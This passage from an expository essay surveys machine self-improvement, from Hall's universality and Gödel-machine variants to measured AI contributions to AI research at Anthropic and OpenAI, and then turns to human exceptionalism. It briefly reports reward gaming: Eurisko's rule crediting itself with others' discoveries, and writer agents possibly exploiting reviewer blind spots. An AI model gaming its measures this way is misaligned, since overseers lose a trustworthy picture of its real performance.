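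Hall asked whether there is a level of ability above which a learning program can improve itself without limit. He called this universality, by analogy with the universality of digital computers, which can mimic one another. Human-level intelligence wouldn't guarantee it. If humans built a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine could presumably build another equally intelligent one, but both the humans and the machine might be unable to build anything better. Speed wouldn't guarantee it either, since a mind that ran a thousand times faster might only reach its limit sooner.

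Hall gave several arguments against universality. Chimpanzees learn a lot, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. Humans don't experience runaway self-improvement either. Also, to learn quickly, a system has to favour some explanations over others from the start, and the more strongly it does so, the fewer subjects it can learn.

On the other side, Hall pointed out that evolution also searches by making small changes and should have stopped at single-celled life, but didn't. He was persuaded by the example of science. A scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and may become too set in her ways to see a new idea. The scientific community escapes these limits because its members start from different assumptions and some turn out to be right. Hall concluded that universality is possible, but would probably take a community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist. He therefore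 expected any takeoff to be slower than many people feared.

Science is weaker evidence than Hall thought. It has shown no limit so far, but discoveries could require more and more resources until progress almost stops. Scientists have also improved their knowledge and instruments, while their brains have stayed much the same. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. But programming is now one of the things AI does best, which is why people have returned to the problem Lenat was working on.

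### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as the first concept of a fully self-referential problem solver.

The designer gives the machine a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own program, along with a utility function that assigns a value to each possible outcome. Part of the program works on its ordinary task while another part searches for a proof that making a particular change now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the program alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

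If the axioms are true, the machine will never make a change that it should have expected to be harmful. But requiring a proof also excludes almost every useful change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. A tool for running tests may help the agent or confuse it, depending on how the model was trained and what else the agent is doing. To prove that the tool helps, you would have to prove how a model with billions of parameters will respond to it on tasks that nobody has seen yet.

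Because of Gödel's theorem, there might also be helpful changes that the machine could never prove helpful from its axioms. A Gödel machine could therefore run for years without changing anything. Human engineers build and test new designs, and almost never prove that they are better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with a single coding agent, built on a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

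1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely choices, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on fifty more if it does well enough.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

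After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human engineer might have thought of the new features, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

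Zhang and colleagues also ran two comparisons to find what caused the gains. In the first, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents never used their skills on the next version, and progress quickly tapered off. In the second, they kept only the latest agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. When they kept the full archive, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents. Hall makes a similar point about science, that an idea that looks unpromising may turn out to be useful years later.

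The features also helped other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

The gains are real but smaller than they may look. The first agent was deliberately simple, and the best one only matched a good human-designed open-source agent. Picking the top scorer out of many also favours lucky agents. The winner scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full set.

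People also fixed much of the process, including the language model, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this for future work because training is so expensive. Even without training the model, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Their system therefore rewrites the software around a fixed model, for one kind of problem that people chose.

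### Better searches and better models

Several groups have since improved the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, traces a line of work from the Darwin Gödel Machine to the Huxley-Gödel Machine. An agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026), so the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the results of all their descendants.

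*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent better evidence about its mistakes. In earlier systems, an agent based each change on one failed attempt at one task. Here it can also compare its attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare its failure with another agent's success at the same task. On Polyglot, this raised a small open model's score from 50.8 to about 93 per cent. Without comparisons between agents, the score reached only 74.6 per cent.

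The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports the scores for SICA, a self-improving coding agent. The systems used different models and, in some cases, different tasks, so the final scores don't show which search method is best. The last two rows are a fair comparison because Liu and colleagues ran both methods with the same model, tasks and budget.

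| System | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 17% | 53% | 36 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, as run by Liu and colleagues | 68.3% | 73.3% | 5 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10 |

A gain of ten points on 60 tasks means solving 47 instead of 41. The number solved by an agent that averages 70 per cent on such tasks will vary by three or four from one set of 60 to another, so luck could explain a good part of that gain, though not the 42-point gain on Polyglot. The agents that evolved on Polyglot also did better on two programming benchmarks they hadn't encountered, rising from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent on one and from 41.7 to 55 per cent on the other.

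The starting scores matter more for the ladder. The Darwin machine's first agent scored 20 per cent and the Mendel machine's scored 68.3 per cent, probably largely because the Mendel machine used a newer model. If so, people added more by training a better model than either machine did by rewriting its scaffold, and a system that can't train its own successor depends on others for the biggest improvements.

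Liu and colleagues ran few searches because each one is expensive, and they don't claim that the method would work outside coding.

### Why other subjects are harder than coding

Coding suits self-improvement for two reasons. A program that gets better at a coding test also gets better at editing its own code, which is how it makes its next improvement. A computer can also check most programming tasks in minutes by running the code.

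Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at editing its own code. They tried the original Darwin Gödel Machine on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and its median score after 100 rounds was zero. When people rewrote its improvement instructions for the task, it reached 0.59. The first agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the zero doesn't mean that the model knew nothing about papers.

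A hyperagent can edit both the part that does the task and the procedure that proposes improvements. It scored 0.71 on the same test without anyone customising it, though this was not statistically significantly different from 0.59. Hyperagents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. These also helped when the researchers moved the agents to a different subject, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, where the original agent had made almost no progress in 50 rounds.

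This is the best evidence so far that a program can get better at improving programs in more than one subject. But Zhang and her colleagues used a fixed model and fixed tests, and say that their results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. The test also measured agreement with past human decisions, so an agent that recognised good research better than the conference's reviewers would have lost points for it.

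The second advantage, a reliable measure of success, is even harder to replace. Without one, a system can't distinguish an improvement from a change that merely looks like one. Early on, Eurisko created a rule that soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat was excited until he found that whenever another rule discovered something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

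A system can learn to judge success, but then it needs a way to check the judge. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the judges improve along with the agents. In their experiment on writing scientific papers, one AI reviewer graded all the writers for a fixed period while rival reviewers competed to match real decisions by human reviewers. A rival could take over only if it matched those decisions better than the current reviewer did. When one did, the system deleted the old reviewer's grades because they were not comparable with the new reviewer's.

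With this method, the share of papers accepted by a separate panel of AI reviewers rose from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent. The papers may not have contained better science, since the writers could have learned to exploit blind spots in the panel. Iacob and colleagues did find that AI reviewers tended to be too lenient towards papers written by AI. They reduced this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting papers that the old one had let through.

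The method still depends on human decisions. People have reviewed thousands of papers and marked thousands of proofs, but no such record exists for a subject that nobody has studied. Iacob and colleagues also acknowledge that human decisions may limit how good the judges can become.

Some subjects have a good measure that is too slow or expensive to use often. A doctor can find out whether a treatment prolongs life, but it may take ten years. Even in chess, small improvements are hard to detect. Suppose that a new version of a program wins 51 per cent of its games against the old one, with no draws. In 100 games, it would be expected to finish only one win above an even score, while chance typically moves the result by five. In about 10,000 games, it would be expected to finish 100 wins above an even score, twice the typical effect of chance. A system making a thousand small changes to itself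 would have to run a test this long for each one, or accept some changes that make it worse.

The self-improving level demands more than any of these experiments did, because people chose the domains in those experiments and supplied the original measure of success. A system at that level would have to decide for itself what counts as doing well in a new domain, and be right often enough to actually improve.

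### How gains add up

Whether self-improvement leads to Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose that the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and that each later gain is r times the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is:

10 + 10r + 10r² + … + 10rⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The formula works for any r except 1, where every round adds 10 points. If r is below 1, the total approaches a ceiling of 10 / (1 − r).

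| r | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.2 | 260 | 1,867 | None |

When r is 0.5, the system has nearly finished improving after five rounds, but when r is 1.2, the tenth gain alone is about 52 points. In this simple model, the sceptics who spoke of a bootstrap fallacy were claiming that r is always below 1, and Hall's universal learner has an r of at least 1.

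A forecaster would need many rounds to tell these cases apart. The second gain is 9 points if r is 0.9 and 12 points if r is 1.2, a difference that could easily be noise on a test with 60 tasks. A system that makes large gains by improving itself for a few rounds may therefore be close to its ceiling.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that r never changes, but r could start above 1 while there are easy improvements to make and fall once the system has made them. In the Red Queen experiment on coding, the version with a fixed judge stopped finding better agents partway through the run, while the version whose judge also improved kept finding them for longer.

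The model also assumes a scale with no upper limit, on which each point represents the same improvement. Benchmarks have neither property. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains may shrink only because the test has become too easy. This makes it hard to estimate r from the results of the Darwin machine and its successors.

This account also leaves out how long each round takes. If the first round takes a month and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten rounds take 1,023 months, or about 85 years, so even an r of 1.2 would not produce anything like an explosion. Rounds could also get shorter as machines take over more of the work, which would bring a system with an r of 0.5 to its ceiling sooner without raising that ceiling.

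Finally, the model covers only one source of improvement. A system could also improve by running on faster chips, learning from better data or working as many cooperating copies. If four such changes each doubled a system's capability, and their effects multiplied, it would become 16 times as capable even if none of the changes helped produce the next. Machines could therefore improve greatly even if r is below 1, with people still doing much of the work of improving them.

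## How much AI now contributes to building AI

The biggest attempts at machine self-improvement are happening inside AI companies, where language models write code, run experiments and help train their successors. Most published figures come from these companies and measure activity, such as how much code a model writes. It is harder to find out how much this work speeds up AI progress, or whether progress would continue without human help.

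*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater AI involvement in research doesn't by itself show that recursive self-improvement is under way. It also says that anyone claiming such a process is autonomous should specify how much people still do, and at which stages.

### Code at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared software in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code.

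Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected this to happen sooner. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. About seven months later, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research doubted that the 90 per cent prediction had come true even at Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code, much of which never becomes part of the shared software. The 80 per cent figure may also be too low, because the company's records miss some of Claude's work.

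The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the additional code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to do that, so the fixes, though useful, didn't save four years of work.

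In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers thought the tools had sped them up. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of survey.

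### Research that Claude "leads"

In September, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

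Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without people.

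AL5 is close to the self-improving level of the ladder, although it covers only AI research. Work at AL4 doesn't qualify, because a person still decides what Claude works on.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is a poor guide to how fast Claude's abilities grew. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. The percentage also doesn't show how important the tasks were. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. Outside researchers could test the ratings by scoring a sample of the same records.

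### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI started counting in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power than before, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

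OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim about an intern, since OpenAI's definition includes human direction, but the agents often needed help with tasks much shorter than the few days mentioned in that definition.

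High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a short plan can matter more than thousands of lines of code. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI says more clearly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### When one stage stays human

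AI can write all of a company's code without making its research much faster. Suppose a team takes ten working days to improve a training method. It spends two days choosing an idea, five writing code, two running experiments and one reviewing the results and the code. The table shows what happens if AI takes over the coding.

| | Choosing | Coding | Experiments | Review | Total days | Speed-up |
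|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | None |
| AI codes eight times faster | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 5.6 | 1.8 times |
| AI codes instantly | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 times |
| AI codes eight times faster, but review takes twice as long | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 6.6 | 1.5 times |

AI writes every line in the last three rows, but the team never works more than twice as fast. To work four times as fast, it would have to finish in two and a half days, but the other stages alone take five. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. AI can help with review too. Anthropic had Claude review past changes to its code and found that an automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website.

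People can also use the time they save to run more projects at once. In the example, without AI, each project takes eight days of a person's time, not counting the experiments, which run unattended. If AI does the coding without supervision, that falls to three days. One person could then handle 2.7 times as many projects, if there were enough computing power for all the experiments. Anthropic expects such gains even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems.

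The limit then becomes how many agents a person can keep track of. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, the agents Anthropic's employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees did. But agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring.

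### Research without a fixed goal

AI has become very good at research with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is.

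In another project, Claude agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

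Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. In 64 per cent of cases, another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's, up from 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers.

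In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, which the original paper's authors then graded.

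The researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and fixed nearly every technical problem they met. They also started with ideas similar to the researchers' own. But they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests and settled for less interesting claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five.

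The agents could get their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. A good researcher might have started again, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop, so they underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent.

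Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But bias is unlikely to explain such low scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in much the same way when it was run on one of the questions. Both companies have released stronger models since then, but nobody has published a repeat of the test with them.

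Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research of this kind. Anthropic argues that very little of it is. In its view, big new ideas come years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, AI could take over most of the work and still be a poor independent researcher. Finding the big new ideas could still limit progress, just as choosing and reviewing limit the team in the example.

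### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The best outside evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, which published a study of Anthropic on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and seeing internal data on training and computing power, as well as results for unreleased models.

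METR estimates that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thinks the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results gives 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but says this number is very uncertain.

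If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. This implies that AI has a much smaller effect than employees report. In informal polls in October, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed isn't the whole company's. Both the polls and METR's estimate could be roughly right if employees were thinking of the tasks AI helps with most.

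Progress over a few months can also be misleading, because one unusually good model can produce a jump without any lasting change of pace. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from a graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on a capability index than a model Anthropic had released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so the pace appeared to triple.

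METR says its own figure might be wrong, partly because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and partly because progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

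Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but progress could accelerate further. This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but also suggests that Claude hasn't reached the self-improving level.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

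AI could speed up AI research while further acceleration still depends on a growing supply of people and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by lead author Tom Cunningham of METR, Althoff and colleagues, examines when progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

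In their model, better AI makes researchers more productive, researchers find more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Algorithms are more efficient if they need less computation to reach the same level of ability. The model measures ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

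return on research × extra research per point × points from better algorithms > 1

The return on research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, so they set the return at 1. They estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points of ability. The condition therefore holds if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

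To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of the earlier model and made them four times as productive by the time of the later one, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been about tenfold.

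On these figures, the left-hand side of the condition is about 0.6 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5). That is below 1, so progress would continue but keep slowing if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research while companies keep adding people and chips.

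The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research depends on computing power as well as labour. But it averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

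Their conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. They use an estimate of threefold a year, but mention another of tenfold. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while research effort only tripled, the return on research would be about 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). The threshold would then fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the rough estimate of 9 per cent. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies need to measure than for deciding whether the loop is strong enough.

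A self-improvement loop that sustained itself for a while could still stall. AI might greatly improve some parts of training but leave others unchanged, which would then account for nearly all the cost. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. A shortage of data, or of chips for testing new ideas, could also stall progress.

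Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities, such as optimising code and other work that a computer can check. AI could then get better at AI research much faster than at medicine or running a business. A machine could transform its own training and still fall short of the self-improving level, which requires improvement in any domain.

### Why task length no longer measures the strongest models well

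METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Globaia, an educational site that reproduces METR's data, describes the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

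According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, 180 times as long, so task length doubled about every three months. Estimates over other periods are somewhat longer. Globaia puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, and Anthropic puts it at roughly four months.

Present tests cannot reliably measure this trend any further. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and said the model was near the upper limit of what it could measure without new tasks. To find a horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell only that its horizon is longer than those tasks, so a 20-hour horizon and a 60-hour one could look much the same.

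Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to find out how long each one takes people. It is also hard to define a weeks-long task in advance without making many of the decisions the test should leave to the agent. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues failed at this kind of decision. A longer horizon on well-defined software tasks wouldn't show that an agent could choose a good research question or recognise a dead end.

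### Forecasts that would test the claim

The main forecasts of automated AI research are for the next few years. The table lists each forecast and the questions about the self-improving level that it would leave open.

| Forecast | Due | What it would leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI could complete tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | Whether AI can choose the tasks |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Whether it can work without supervision |
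| Jack Clark of Anthropic: 60% chance of AI that could build its own successor autonomously | End of 2028 | Whether it can improve itself outside AI research |
| METR's 2025 panel: 8% or 20% chance that progress in effective compute triples in speed | 2029 | How much of the increase comes from AI |

Anthropic's forecast follows from the trend in task length. If a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 doubles every four months, it reaches 96 hours by February 2027 and 192 hours by June, or nearly five 40-hour working weeks. METR would need much longer tasks to confirm this.

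OpenAI could meet its target without reaching the self-improving level, because the company describes a researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI judged for itself that it had met its target for a research intern, so an outside test would make a claim of success in 2028 much more convincing.

Clark's forecast comes closest to the self-improving level, because it requires a system that can build its successor without people. The forecasts from METR's panel are more cautious. They concern effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave an 8 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and experts gave 20 per cent. Both groups made their forecasts in August 2025, before most of the recent evidence appeared.

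People may also decide to slow the work down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the time the company announced the research intern. Slowing work on one model may not slow AI research by as much. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for safety reasons in August, computing power for training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

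METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those agents produce papers that the original authors would accept, researchers could then let the agents choose the questions themselves.

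## Would self-improving machines end human exceptionalism?

If AI agents began to choose their own research questions and build their own successors, many people would conclude that humans were no longer special. Whether they would be right depends on what they mean by "special". Human exceptionalism can be any of three claims:

1. Humans differ in kind from other animals.
2. Humans differ in kind from any machine.
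3. No mind could differ in kind from a human one.

Two minds differ in kind if one can do something the other could never do, no matter how much extra speed, memory and time it had. A slow reader differs from a fast one only in degree. But if no amount of extra memory or practice would let a dog read, people differ from dogs in kind, at least in that respect.

The table shows what a machine at each level would do to each claim.

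| Claim | Animal level | Turing-test level | Self-improving level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different from animals | No threat | No direct threat | No direct threat |
| Different from machines | No threat | Refutes it if the difference is meant to be conversation | Refutes it if the difference is meant to be originality or choosing one's own problems |
| No higher kind of mind | No threat | No threat | Refutes it only if machines come to understand things that people never could |

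The second claim is the most vulnerable. An animal-level machine wouldn't have troubled Descartes, because his two tests are much closer to what the upper levels require. Progress up the ladder can't refute versions of the claim based on consciousness or a soul, because the ladder measures only behaviour.

### Humans and other animals

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's mistake* that he was wrong. They accepted that humans and animals are biologically continuous, but thought this hid an equally deep break between human and animal minds. They located the break in reasoning about higher-order relations, or relations between relations.

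A crow might notice that two stones have the same shape, which is a relation between two things. To see that a kennel is to a dog as a nest is to a bird, you have to recognise that two relations match, even though a kennel looks nothing like a nest.

Penn and colleagues compare humans and animals with a physical symbol system, the AI pioneer Allen Newell's term for a machine that stores symbols and combines them by rules. A digital computer is the standard example. In their view, humans come much closer to being such a system than any animal does. Their argument for the first claim therefore does not support the second, because it holds that humans differ from animals by thinking more like a computer.

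MindBlog's *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008) reports that most of the published commentaries vigorously opposed the claim of a discontinuity, and that several cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. *A reconstruction theory of relational schema induction* describes the usual test, in which researchers train an animal to respond to whether two things are the same or different, then show it a pair it has never seen. Even bees can learn something about sameness, since they do significantly better than chance on new pairs, where an animal that had only memorised particular colours would have to guess.

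Sameness between two things is a first-order relation. In a harder test, the animal sees a matching pair, such as two circles, and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some chimpanzees and crows have passed versions of this test, though critics suspect they may just respond to how varied a picture looks. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody yet knew which early experiences lead children to think about relations. Giving animals the same experiences might help them do it too, in which case tests on animals without that preparation understate what they could learn.

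Penn and colleagues told their critics that their own view was closer to Darwin's than to the views of many of their contemporaries. They had also described the break between human and animal minds as a discontinuity in the "degree" to which minds resemble a symbol system, so the line between degree and kind is less sharp than their main claim suggests.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* denies a difference in kind between humans and other animals. It identifies four ingredients of intelligence, namely invention, complex inference, self-awareness and a body, and argues that many animals have all four to some extent. Chimpanzees, for example, shape their termite-catching tools in several stages and sometimes finish a tool before trying it, which suggests that they have the final form in mind. The paper accepts that no other animal does science, and that animals seem to invent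 only by gradual trial and error.

The paper makes one exception, for complex language, and it is a big one because a defender of the first claim could say that language is the difference in kind. According to the paper, human achievements don't require a different sort of mind, because language, especially in writing, let people build up knowledge together over many generations. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli thought that language and culture alone could not explain the gap between human and animal minds.

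The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would compare animals that had language with people who didn't. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post its author labels free speculation, suggests that orangutans with language might eventually outcompete otherwise normal humans without it. The few cases of children who grew up without language are a poor substitute for the experiment. Genie, an American girl, spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully learned a first language, but she also suffered severe abuse.

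Machines bear only indirectly on this dispute. Language models became fluent largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more data. If an increase in scale can change ability that much in machines, the same might be true of brains, although people learn from far less text than language models do.

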